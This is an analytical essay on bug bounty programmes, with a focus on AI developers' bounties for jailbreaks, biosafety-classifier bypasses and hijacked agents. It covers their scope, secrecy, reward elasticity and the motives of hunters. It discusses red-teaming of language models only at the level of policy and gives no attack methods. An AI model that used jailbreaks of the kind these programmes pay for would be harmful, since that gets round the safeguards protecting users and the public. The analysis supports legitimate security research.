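| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in products and infrastructure, excluding model behaviour | $100,000 | Public | Confidential until OpenAI releases the details, which it aims to do within 90 days |
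| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls; excludes jailbreaks | $7,500, according to Quinn | Public | No non-disclosure agreement in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 (July 2026) | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, data theft, help with phishing, model theft; excludes jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Public | Reasonable notice before disclosure (2024 statement) |
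| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws in Copilot; excludes problems with content | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Public aged 14 or over, with exceptions | Confidential until fixed; exploit details for 30 more days |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data (July 2025) | – | – | – |
| xAI | No bounty for model failures (July 2025) | – | – | – |

Both biology programmes pay for jailbreaks, but they are open only to participants they select and require a non-disclosure agreement. The public programmes of OpenAI and Google exclude jailbreaks, and Microsoft's excludes problems with content. These companies therefore offer hunters almost no way to be paid for a jailbreak and then write about it.

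A failure in a product built on another company's model may qualify for neither company's public bounties. Microsoft tells hunters to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If someone gets Copilot to write text it should refuse to write, Microsoft's bounty excludes the report because it concerns content. If she reports it to OpenAI as a flaw in the underlying model, both of OpenAI's public bounties exclude it as a jailbreak. She could apply to the biology programme, but only if her method is universal and works on the biosafety challenge.

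Top rewards can also mislead people about what a company values. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker run code on its systems, but only up to $8,000 for a critical flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a model's response. An incomplete report of either flaw earns a tenth as much. Microsoft also offers up to $30,000 for flaws in the version of Copilot in its office software. Across the wider sample, Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered a higher top reward for an AI flaw than for a traditional one.

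### Secrecy and safe harbour

Google says of its bounties, "we buy bugs, not silence". Bug hunters must give Google time to fix a flaw before they publish, but the company does not try to control what they disclose or how.

Microsoft's terms are stricter, and in effect they let the company decide how long the public waits to learn about a flaw. A hunter may give a high-level description once Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but must wait another 30 days before releasing working exploit code or details that would make attacks easier. If she sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix, she loses eligibility for the bounty. She might publish anyway if the fix took two years, but Microsoft could then ask for its money back and ban her.

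Anthropic's confidentiality requirement has no end date. Participants may say that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved, or details of the classifiers, the questions or the other participants. Anthropic may keep and publish the data participants submit.

Anthropic says the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, which explains little. More specific reasons are plausible. A successful report contains detailed information about biological threats, so a developer would want to know who is producing it. If the test questions were published, people could tailor a jailbreak to them, and the questions would no longer show whether the method was universal. Even after a jailbreak is fixed, it may help someone find a variant or still work on another company's model.

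Vetting also reduces the number of worthless reports. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that widely available AI tools had caused a surge in vulnerability reports, and that the surge had led the Internet Bug Bounty to stop accepting new ones. Microsoft now reserves the right to remove hunters who submit many reports that no human has checked. Requiring an application is cruder than removing hunters this way, because it excludes people before anyone has seen their work.

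These are good arguments for choosing participants and keeping methods secret, but much weaker ones for keeping the results secret. A developer could publish how many people took part, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long each repair took, without revealing how to repeat the attacks.

Piao and colleagues found that 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI offered researchers some form of safe harbour, or legal protection, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't mention AI. They think this is because companies with more developed policies are also more likely to mention AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI research in particular has become safer for researchers.

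Under its safe harbour, Microsoft promises not to sue hunters or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty terms. It treats research that follows the terms as authorised under US computer crime law, and it waives conflicting restrictions in its other site policies. But Microsoft alone decides whether a breach was in good faith, and it can't stop a third party from suing. AI agents often work across several companies' services, so a hunter who tests whether an agent can be hijacked through another firm's calendar service needs that firm's permission too.

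A hunter who disputes Microsoft's decision can ask once for a review, within 30 days, and the company's second answer is final. The terms limit any damages she can recover to $100.

### What the rules hide from the public

Secrecy and limited scope both make it harder to learn from a bounty how often a model fails. In its 2024 post, Google said it had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to make a change, and Google paid more than $50,000 in total. The programme excluded jailbreaks, so people who read the rules had little reason to report them, and these figures don't show how common jailbreaks were.

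More recent totals have the same limitation. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports over $17 million paid to over 700 researchers in 2025, but this covers all of the company's bounties.

A change in a programme's rules can also be mistaken for a change in the product. In September 2025 Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from the table of flaws that earn awards in its Copilot programme, to match its revised classification of AI flaws. Awards in that category would then drop to zero even if the model were no harder to manipulate, since some of the same flaws may now count under another name or earn nothing.

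When participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, outsiders may not even know how many failures have been found. Participants in Anthropic's programme cannot say whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak, or how many people have. The public depends on Anthropic to publish the result, and a company has more reason to publish a good result than a bad one. Anthropic still learns the result and may do more safety work in response. Secrecy can therefore make a programme poor evidence for the public without making it less useful to the developer.

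### A critique from June 2026

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing programmes are too narrow and too closed. Its author thinks developers should pay for almost any failure that could cause substantial harm, including jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, and should make entry easier for people without a track record. The post also recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, so hunters waste less time and can see whether a company pays fairly.

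The post mainly criticises OpenAI's safety bounty. It objects to a requirement that failures be reproducible at least half the time, because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. The point about danger is fair, but the post partly misdescribes the rule. OpenAI's launch announcement applies the 50 percent threshold only to agents hijacked by a third party's text. The post itself quotes another passage in which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not a fluke.

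Dropping the threshold could lead hunters to submit large numbers of single prompts like the one at DEF CON. A developer could avoid some of these by accepting single successes only for the most dangerous kinds of output. The post suggests that language models could help grade the reports. This might make a lower threshold practical, but it would also give hunters a reason to look for reports that fool the grader.

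According to the post, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. But OpenAI announced the programme as new on 25 March 2026, so the six rewards may have come in under three months rather than about eleven. That would be at least two a month instead of roughly one every two months, which is still low for a company with hundreds of millions of users but much less odd for a programme that has just opened. OpenAI has also since doubled the $25,000 biology reward listed in the post, and the $20,000 maximum the post gives for Google leaves out the multipliers.

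Even if the payment figures are right, they have several possible explanations. The author thinks it most likely that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Low rewards could also have limited the number of finds by keeping skilled hunters away. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected the ones it didn't pay for.

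The post's last suggestion is that developers study whether their bounties help at all, since the effect may be negligible. Such a study would be more informative than a wider scope or a higher reward alone, because a developer could compare what bounty hunters found with what its own staff had already found.

### Pressure to have a programme

Some developers may offer bounties partly because outsiders expect them to. The Future of Life Institute's index gives a company a reason to have a programme, since a blank entry next to a competitor's is embarrassing. In its July 2025 comparison, the institute listed no programme for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. For OpenAI, it listed a December 2024 scheme that gave safety researchers early access to models, with no announced payments. The comparison describes each programme's scope and sometimes its reward, but not how many reports a company accepted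 or what it fixed.

Governments have applied some pressure too. In 2023 several leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included offering bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in AI systems, or adding AI to an existing bounty. The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, agreed the same year, encourages similar measures. Piao and colleagues classed nine vendors as active supporters of AI reports, and three of them said they followed frameworks of this kind.

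Google and Microsoft both launched AI bounties in October 2023, so the timing is consistent with a promise to a government having prompted them. But companies would have had reasons to update their bounties without such a promise, because ChatGPT had become popular earlier that year and they were adding language models to their products and seeing people attack them. Some policies mention the EU's AI Act, but Piao and colleagues found it among the laws that hunters have to obey.

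If an index or a commitment rewards a company simply for having a bounty, the company can satisfy it most cheaply with a programme that has a narrow scope, a high advertised maximum reward and few payouts. It might then use the programme to justify spending less on its own testing. An index would be harder to satisfy this way if it gave credit for publishing how many reports a company received, how many it accepted and how long it took to fix the problems.

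## Payment records: what higher rewards change

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for its least important products stayed the same. The change is a fairly good natural experiment because Google began paying much more for flaws in roughly the same software.

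Wang and colleagues compared what hunters found before and after the increase. All six researchers list Google as an affiliation and used its internal records. Outsiders can't check those records, but they contain far more than the totals Google publishes.

The researchers counted bugs rather than reports, since most reports to Google lead to nothing and a few lead to repairs in several products. They counted each distinct security flaw once, dated it by when the report arrived, and left out anything found through special grants or in-person events, which Google often aims at its best bug hunters.

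The programme with higher rewards, including a bounty for Google's Cloud products that split off in October 2024, received 957 bugs from 487 people in 2023 and 2024. (The monthly averages in the paper add up to about 927, a difference too small to matter here.) The comparison programmes were two others at Google, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. Together they received 367 bugs from 199 people.

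### Did hunters find more bugs overall?

The simplest method is to compare monthly averages. Hunters found 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 a month after it, a rise of 12.9, or about 37 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 22.0 extra bugs a month, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be small.

The average would also go up if the number of bugs had been climbing steadily for two years and the reward had made no difference. A regression discontinuity design is meant to rule this out. It fits one trend to the months before the change and another to the months after, then measures the jump between the two in July 2024. The estimated jump is 10.1 bugs a month, with an interval from −8.0 to 28.2, which is compatible with no jump. The method may also miss a delayed effect, since a hunter who starts work in July because of the new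 rewards might not find a serious flaw until October.

In another test, two separate trend lines fit the data better than a single line, but this shows only that something changed around July.

The two comparison programmes give a rough idea of what would have happened without the higher rewards. They went from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month, a rise of 11 percent that could easily be due to chance. If the main programme would have grown by 11 percent anyway, the higher rewards account for about 9 extra bugs a month.

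Google announced the Cloud bounty only three months after raising the rewards, so publicity for the launch could explain part of the rise. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, which had made up roughly 40 percent of the total, the overall increase disappeared. They point out that a large grant in December 2024 drew top hunters away from the rest of the programme. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the original estimate reliable. I think the higher rewards probably brought in more bugs overall, but that the evidence for this is weak.

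### A stronger result for the most valuable flaws

The evidence is stronger for the flaws Google most wanted. Its reviewers assign each bug a tier based on the affected product's importance, rate the severity of the attack separately, and mark some reports as having exceptional merit. Top-tier bugs rose by 3.0 a month. The discontinuity estimate is 2.3 and statistically significant, and the rise remains when the Cloud bugs are excluded. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any of these categories.

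Wang and colleagues then calculated elasticities from the number of distinct bugs and the average reward Google actually paid.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

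An elasticity of 7.24 would mean that raising the average reward by 10 percent brings in about 72 percent more top-tier bugs. Judging from the paper's percentages, hunters found only about six top-tier bugs in the eighteen months before the increase and about twenty in the six months after it. If they had found nine in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

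The average reward is also an awkward measure of price, because it rises both when Google pays more for the same flaw and when hunters report more valuable flaws. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76 percent although the posted rewards stayed about the same. In the main programme it rose by 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175, and some of that increase probably came from more valuable flaws. If the reward for a typical flaw only doubled, the overall elasticity would be 0.37 instead of 0.21.

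Relabelling could also have affected the results for tiers. Google redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the rewards, so reviewers might have put some flaws in the top tier that would previously have gone elsewhere. I doubt that relabelling explains everything, because high-merit reports also increased, although the same reviewers judged merit.

Multiplying the averages gives monthly payments of about $53,000 before the increase and $202,000 after it. Google therefore paid about $148,000 more a month for 12.9 additional bugs, or about $11,500 each. Much of that money went to more serious flaws, so this isn't the price of an average bug. But a manager deciding between a higher reward and another engineer should compare the engineer's cost with the cost of the *additional* bugs, which can be several times the average payment.

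### Veterans and a few productive newcomers

The number of people who reported to the programme for the first time each month stayed about the same after July 2024, and most newcomers still never found a real bug. But a small group of unusually productive people began reporting. When Wang and colleagues compared how many bugs newcomers found in their first six months, the increase came from several people rather than one exceptional hunter.

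People who had taken part before the increase also found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, but their share of all bugs did not noticeably change. They seem to have moved to better-paid targets. The share of bugs in ordinary Google applications fell by about half.

Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional hunters from incidental ones. Someone who notices a flaw while using a Google product needs a reward large enough to make reporting it worthwhile, but tripling the reward won't make her notice three times as many flaws. A professional can choose which programme to work on for the next month, so a higher reward can attract more of her time. The explanation fits the data well, although the records don't include hunters' jobs or motives.

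The productive newcomers could have been more skilled than earlier ones, or willing to work harder for more money. They might also have come from other companies' bounty programmes. Almost none came from Google's own comparison programmes, but the researchers couldn't track hunters outside Google. If these newcomers had previously been finding flaws for another company, that company lost some of the work Google gained.

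### How the older records compare

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), also found a low elasticity, estimated at 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. It used more than 50,000 valid reports made between August 2014 and January 2020 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. Ng worked for HackerOne, so the study could include private programmes as well as public ones. In its main model, doubling the bounty is associated with about 0.55 more valid reports a month, and the median programme received four a month.

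This result is consistent with the large elasticities at Google, because the comparable figure there is the one for all bugs, and 0.21 is almost the same. Wang and colleagues could separate the rare, valuable bugs from the rest, whereas Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity and say that they probably underestimated the elasticity as a result. If hunters report only one severe flaw in a month, the average bounty is high and the count is low, so high pay appears to go with few reports. HackerOne staff also told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced hunters cared least about price and the best hunters cared more, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues later found.

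There are other reasons to expect different estimates. The median of the average bounties in the HackerOne data was $367, so even a large percentage increase might be too small to change anyone's plans. Sridhar and Ng also compared months and programmes that differed in many ways, whereas Google made one large change on a known date. They used statistical methods to account for some of these differences, but their model left about 60 percent of the variation in reports unexplained.

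*An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) examined HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. It found that better-paying programmes on HackerOne received more reports. This correlation is hard to interpret because companies that pay well may also be famous or have more software to attack. The study also found that many programmes received fewer reports over time.

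Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, measured this decline in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme with 100 discoveries in its first week would have about 40 in its tenth week and 16 in its hundredth. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern, including Twitter's, where discoveries stayed almost constant.

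Maillart and colleagues found that each hunter tends to exhaust the bugs she can find in a programme, so the decline doesn't mean that the product is running out of flaws. It made sense for her to move to a new programme because the rewards for later bugs, though higher, didn't make up for the difficulty of finding them. New hunters found new bugs, and doubling the number of hunters went with slightly more than double the number of bugs.

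They also found that each new programme launched in a month coincided with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng disagree, arguing that companies may join a platform because existing programmes are getting lots of reports, which would confuse cause and effect. After trying to correct for this, they found no significant loss to older programmes. But Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, did find that new programmes took reports from existing ones, and it did not confirm that reports decline as programmes age. The elasticity was the same in both versions, so I trust the low overall elasticity more than either side's estimate of competition between programmes.

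*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, an average of roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox, an average of roughly $3,000. Firefox's rewards were fixed, while Chrome's were typically low with a chance of a very large payment. Mozilla didn't get more flaws by paying more for each one, but the products and rules were too different for this to be a test of price. Chrome had more than twice as many rewarded flaws, but Firefox had far more flaws of critical severity, so the number of bounties was a misleading guide to which browser was more dangerous, at least by that measure.

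### Why a rising count can mislead

Bug counts in Google's programme changed most likely because hunters moved to the products that paid more. Bugs in the top tier, which covers Google's most sensitive products, rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. The paper's percentages imply that bugs in ordinary applications fell from about ten a month to seven. Wang and colleagues know of no significant change in the software covered by the programme in 2024. A journalist who saw only the counts could conclude that the most sensitive products had become ten times worse and ordinary applications had improved by a third.

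The same problem affects comparisons over longer periods. If the overall elasticity is somewhere between 0.09 and 0.45, a company that doubles its average reward should expect roughly 9 to 45 percent more bugs from an unchanged product, so a 30 percent rise would not be evidence that the product had become less safe. If a company left its rewards unchanged for several years, the count could also fall because hunters got bored or ran out of ideas, and the company might be tempted to report the fall as an improvement in security.

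Rule changes like Microsoft's to its Copilot programme add to the problem. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) made a simple, reproducible test case a condition for rewarding reports about Firefox.

Mozilla also mentioned a recent increase in duplicate reports, which is a reason to be careful with the elasticities above, since they all come from before hunters widely used AI tools. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis at the end of 2024 partly for this reason. The numbers of bugs and newcomers kept growing in 2025, but top-tier and high-merit finds seemed to taper off later that year. By then AI-written reports were overloading reviewers, other companies had raised their rewards, and Google had added AI products to one of the comparison programmes. The researchers say it's hard to tell how much of the later growth came from the 2024 reward increase.

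If a tool can search a large codebase cheaply, a higher reward might bring in many more reports than it used to. But more of them would probably be duplicates, so the number of distinct bugs found could rise much less. It is hard to guess whether most of the extra reports would be new bugs or duplicates.

I am even more cautious about applying the estimates to jailbreaks. A hunter can often reword one jailbreak twenty times in an afternoon, as the DEF CON participants did when there was $50 to collect, but she can't produce twenty versions of a missing identity check. Small rewards may therefore bring in many more single jailbreaks. Universal jailbreaks seem more like Google's top-tier flaws because they are rare and take skill to find, so a large reward might attract a few very good people. This is a guess by analogy that none of these studies tests.

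### OpenAI's 409 rewarded vulnerabilities

OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between its launch in April 2023 and late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is hard to interpret this total.

The timing is missing, but an earlier figure gives some indication of it. The Record's count of 50 by mid-June 2023 works out at about 24 a month. If both figures count the same thing, the other 359 arrived over the next 33 months or so, at about 11 a month. Such a slowdown could mean that OpenAI's products became more secure, but it would also fit the pattern Maillart and colleagues found, in which hunters rush to a new programme and then drift away. OpenAI's products multiplied over the same period, which should have given hunters more to find.

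OpenAI's fivefold increase in its top reward also came during this period, in 2025. With monthly figures for each severity level, researchers could run a crude version of the Google study to see whether better reports followed. A single total can't show whether the higher reward attracted anyone, and it counts a trivial flaw the same as a catastrophic one.

Like OpenAI's earlier figures, the total covers only the software around the model. Readers who see it in an article about AI safety could easily miss this.

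### Flaws that staff would have found anyway

Finifter and colleagues calculated that bounty hunters had found 28 percent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's. OpenAI's total of 409 is less useful because it isn't given as a share of the flaws the company repaired. If the 409 were also 28 percent of those flaws, OpenAI would have repaired about 1,460 in total. If they were 80 percent, it would have repaired about 510, and its dependence on outsiders ought to worry it.

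Even a percentage like this doesn't show what staff would have found without the bounty. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) restated this as bounties can be up to 100 times more cost-effective. Each year, Chrome's programme cost about $193,000 and produced 167 rewarded flaws. For it to be 100 times more cost-effective, employees costing the same amount would have to find fewer than two flaws a year between them. I find that hard to believe of competent staff with access to the whole codebase.

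Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the valuable bugs in their data differ from those Google would have found itself. Their records begin when an outsider sends a report, so they don't include the time staff spent searching or the flaws staff found first. The study therefore can't show whether Google's engineers searched more or less after July 2024.

Google may already have some of the evidence needed to tell whether its engineers searched less for flaws after rewards increased. Its reviewers can close a report because staff had already found the same flaw. If engineers had cut back their searches, these closures should have become a smaller share of otherwise valid reports. The share could also fall because hunters had moved to harder targets, so the comparison would need to be between flaws of the same kind.

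## Surveys and interviews: who takes part, and why

Google paid 632 bounty hunters in 68 countries in 2023, according to Wang and colleagues. To find out why bounty hunters take part, researchers have to ask them.

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list everything that influenced their choice of programme, along with the benefits and frustrations of the work. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, which 159 hunters then rated on seven-point scales. They also interviewed 24 hunters to find out why particular factors mattered.

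Of the 159 participants, 147 were men, 124 were under 30, and more than half spent less than ten hours a week on bounties. Sixty-four lived in South Asia and 22 in North America. Among the 115 who reported their yearly income from bounties, 90 made less than $30,000 and 12 made $75,000 or more.

Akgul and colleagues probably reached most of their survey respondents by writing to 586 hunters who had a public bug report from the first half of 2020. Everyone on that list had already succeeded at least once, so the survey mostly misses people who tried and gave up.

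### Money, learning and reputation

The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "very important" to "extremely important" may not be the same size as the step below it. They looked only at which of two factors a hunter rated higher. From these comparisons they estimated a worth, π, for each factor, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is

πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

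Money has a worth of 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so the chance that a hunter prefers money to reputation is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.048), or about 80 percent. The last column below shows the same calculation for the other benefits.

| Benefit of bounty hunting | Listed unprompted (of 56) | Worth | Chance that a hunter prefers money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 | 53% |
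| Enjoyment or challenge | 20 | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbour | 4 | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 16 | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career prospects | 11 | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community of hackers | 3 | 0.071 | 73% |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and similar rewards | 4 | 0.013 | 94% |

Money is bug bounty hunters' strongest motive, though learning is a close second. If learning and enjoyment together count as curiosity, then curiosity matters to them about as much as money, and both matter more than public service or the hope of a job.

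The low score for reputation surprised Akgul and colleagues, because earlier research had suggested that it might motivate hunters about as much as money. This may be partly because reputation is mainly useful for getting other things. Five interviewees said it brought them invitations to private programmes, and nine said that companies don't take hunters seriously without it. A hunter who builds a reputation to earn more could honestly rate money high and reputation low. Some hunters may also be reluctant to admit wanting fame.

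Bugcrowd's own research is more flattering to hunters. Route Fifty's *What drives white-hat hackers?* (2020) reported that the platform's survey of nearly 3,500 people found they hunted for the flexible hours and the chance to improve their skills, rather than for money. Bugcrowd sells companies access to these people, so it has a reason to present them as dedicated professionals. Still, eight of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed also said something mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because the bugs there were easier to find.

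These answers are compatible with the Google records, in which higher rewards brought in a few very productive newcomers. A survey gives each hunter equal weight, but a small number of people find a large share of the bugs. A company could learn a lot from the average hunter's motives if it wants thousands of people to try its product, but those motives are probably a poor guide if it wants a handful of universal jailbreaks.

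### Slow replies and disputed decisions

Hunters' most serious complaint was that companies were slow to reply or didn't reply at all. The next most serious was disappointment with a company's decision, such as a lower severity rating than the hunter expected. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. One described programmes that got the information they needed, fixed the bug, lowered its severity and then stopped answering.

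These are one side's accounts of the disputes, and some hunters admitted to causing problems themselves. Six interviewees said hunters' reports could be unclear, and one sometimes forgot to read the whole scope before submitting. But even an unjustified grievance can change what a hunter does. Two interviewees said they might keep quiet about a possible bug to avoid an argument over scope. Another said exploiting bugs became more attractive when programmes frustrated him. This fits Zhou and Hui's economic model, in which hackers compare the reward for reporting a flaw with the value of misusing it.

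AI developers should expect more of these disputes, because a chatbot's failures are harder to reproduce and judge than ordinary bugs.

Hunters also go unpaid when a search finds nothing. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers for *Bounty Everything* and describe bounty hunting as insecure gig work. Four of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed kept a full-time job outside bounties for financial stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting full-time. One of the five thought he could make more than $150,000 a year but didn't want to depend on irregular payments.

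Paying only for success selects for people who can afford to earn nothing. Suppose a hunter thinks that 100 hours of work would give her a 2 percent chance of winning Anthropic's top reward of $35,000. Her expected income is $700, or $7 an hour, and she will most likely earn nothing. The offer makes sense for someone who has a salary and enjoys the problem, or whose chance is much better than 2 percent, but much less sense for a competent hunter who needs the income to pay rent.

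### People at the margins of the field

Bugcrowd's survey found that 94 percent of hunters were male and 90 percent were white or Asian. For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalised groups between January and June 2021 about what the work was like for them. The participants included women, Black and Latina people, and LGBTQ+ people, and all lived in North America or Europe.

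Most participants had found their own way into the field. Twelve got there through a related interest, such as cheating at video games or exploring a school network, and nine through family or friends. Seven were drawn to the subject itself. Only one, who could make $2,000 or $3,000 from bounties in a weekend, said money first attracted her.

Participants had trouble getting help once they had started. Six found other experts unwilling to share information, and eight described feeling like impostors. Eight reported sexism, three racism and three sexual assault, against themselves or someone close to them. Good mentors helped a lot, but participants without a job in security found it hard to get one. Three used anonymous usernames to avoid discrimination.

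Fulton and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't show how much more often marginalised people have these bad experiences. Their participants had also managed to enter the field, so the study leaves out people who were driven away. The study is only partly about bounties, because seven of the 16 participants had never taken part in a bounty programme and many of the bad experiences happened at work or at hacking events.

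The finding about anonymity matters for AI programmes because some require hunters to identify themselves. A hunter who reports an ordinary software flaw under a pseudonym doesn't have to reveal her sex or race. A developer that vets applicants for a biology programme has good reasons for needing to know who they are, but identifying them removes this protection. Even unvetted channels often ask for a name. Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting channels they compared allowed anonymous reports.

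A narrow pool of testers is also likely to miss some failures. Young men from a few countries, for example, would probably notice fewer of the outputs that are acceptable in one culture but taboo in another than a more varied group would.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Akgul and colleagues recruited their bug hunters years before AI developers began paying for jailbreaks. The hunters' complaints about slow replies and unfair decisions probably apply to AI programmes too, because they concern how companies treat people, but it is less certain that the ranking of motives does.

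A person needs some technical skill to attack a web server, but anyone who can write can try to jailbreak a chatbot. The people who test AI models therefore probably include many who do not consider themselves bounty hunters and whose motives may differ from those of people who do.

Hunters choose programmes mainly by scope, which Akgul and colleagues found mattered more than the reward. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a broad scope because it gave them more places to look. Most public AI programmes exclude jailbreaks, so hunters motivated by money have little reason to look for them. People who still do are more likely to be motivated by curiosity, attention or principle.

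Principled motives rarely appear in these surveys. The closest item on the list was altruism, which Akgul and colleagues described as improving cybersecurity to help others. That description doesn't cover someone who publishes a jailbreak because she believes adults should be able to ask a model anything, or because she thinks a developer is exaggerating how safe its product is. A larger reward might not interest someone with either motive if it required her to keep quiet.

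Longpre and colleagues gathered more direct evidence about AI testers between June and August 2025. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and asked red teamers and security researchers to try a new reporting form on real flaws they had already found. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even fewer knew about the public bodies that coordinate reports of security flaws. The researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish later, and who the recipient of a report would tell.

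This evidence about obstacles is useful but limited. Fourteen of the 49 experts were academics and nine worked for AI developers or companies such as Nvidia and Hugging Face, so the group may have little in common with people who post jailbreaks under a pseudonym. Longpre and colleagues were building their own reporting system, which gave them a reason to emphasise the faults of other systems. They didn't rank the testers' motives.

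### Why some people publish a jailbreak at once

Longpre and colleagues blame confusing channels for a poor reporting culture in which many people post jailbreaks on social media. That seems right for some of these people, since writing one public post is much easier than filling in a different form for every affected company.

A tester may also expect the company to ignore her report, while a public post at least gets a reaction from somebody. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible changes to the characters in a text could mislead their language models. The companies responded little, and most did not fix the problem at the time.

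Secrecy gives people another reason to publish. Telang and Hydari (2025) say in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs* that bounties help to reduce uncoordinated disclosure, but that vendors often control when the public learns of a flaw. This can delay repairs and leave users unaware of the risk. A tester who shares this worry might decide that publishing is responsible. She would have a fair argument if the flaw were an ordinary one and the company had done nothing for months. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that reveals dangerous information, because publishing it gives everyone the method, and users can do little to avoid the danger even after being warned.

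Publishing can also be hard work. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Considered Stressful*, Moura and Heidemann (2023) describe accidentally discovering a flaw in the internet's domain name system, having never been through a disclosure. They found that going public could be effective, but that it took more time and was more emotionally draining than they had expected. Their flaw needed careful explanation, and that effort might discourage someone from publishing a software flaw. It hardly applies to a chatbot breaking its rules, because a screenshot of that needs very little explanation.

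Attention is another motive. Reputation ranked near the bottom of software bug hunters' motives, but they can build one within a platform by reporting valid bugs. People whose jailbreaks are out of scope can't do that, and under a programme's non-disclosure agreement they couldn't discuss their successes. Social media may be the only place where they can get credit.

These explanations call for different remedies. If people publish because they don't know where to report, a single well-known form that sends each report to every affected developer should mean fewer jailbreaks are posted before anyone reports them. Longpre and colleagues have built such a form. If it becomes well known and people keep posting jailbreaks at the same rate, attention, distrust or principle probably matters more than not knowing where to report. Developers could address some of these motives with quick replies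 and public credit, which would cost much less than higher rewards.

### How entry rules choose the participants

Among the software bug hunters interviewed, eleven preferred private programmes and nine preferred public ones. Private programmes usually have fewer competitors, but public ones often have a wider scope. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) describes a trade-off for companies, in which a selected group of hunters sends fewer reports, but those reports may be better.

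Selecting hunters by past success makes it hard for beginners to get invited, because they have no reputation and no accepted reports with which to build one. A record of finding flaws in websites may also be a poor guide to who can find a universal jailbreak in an AI system.

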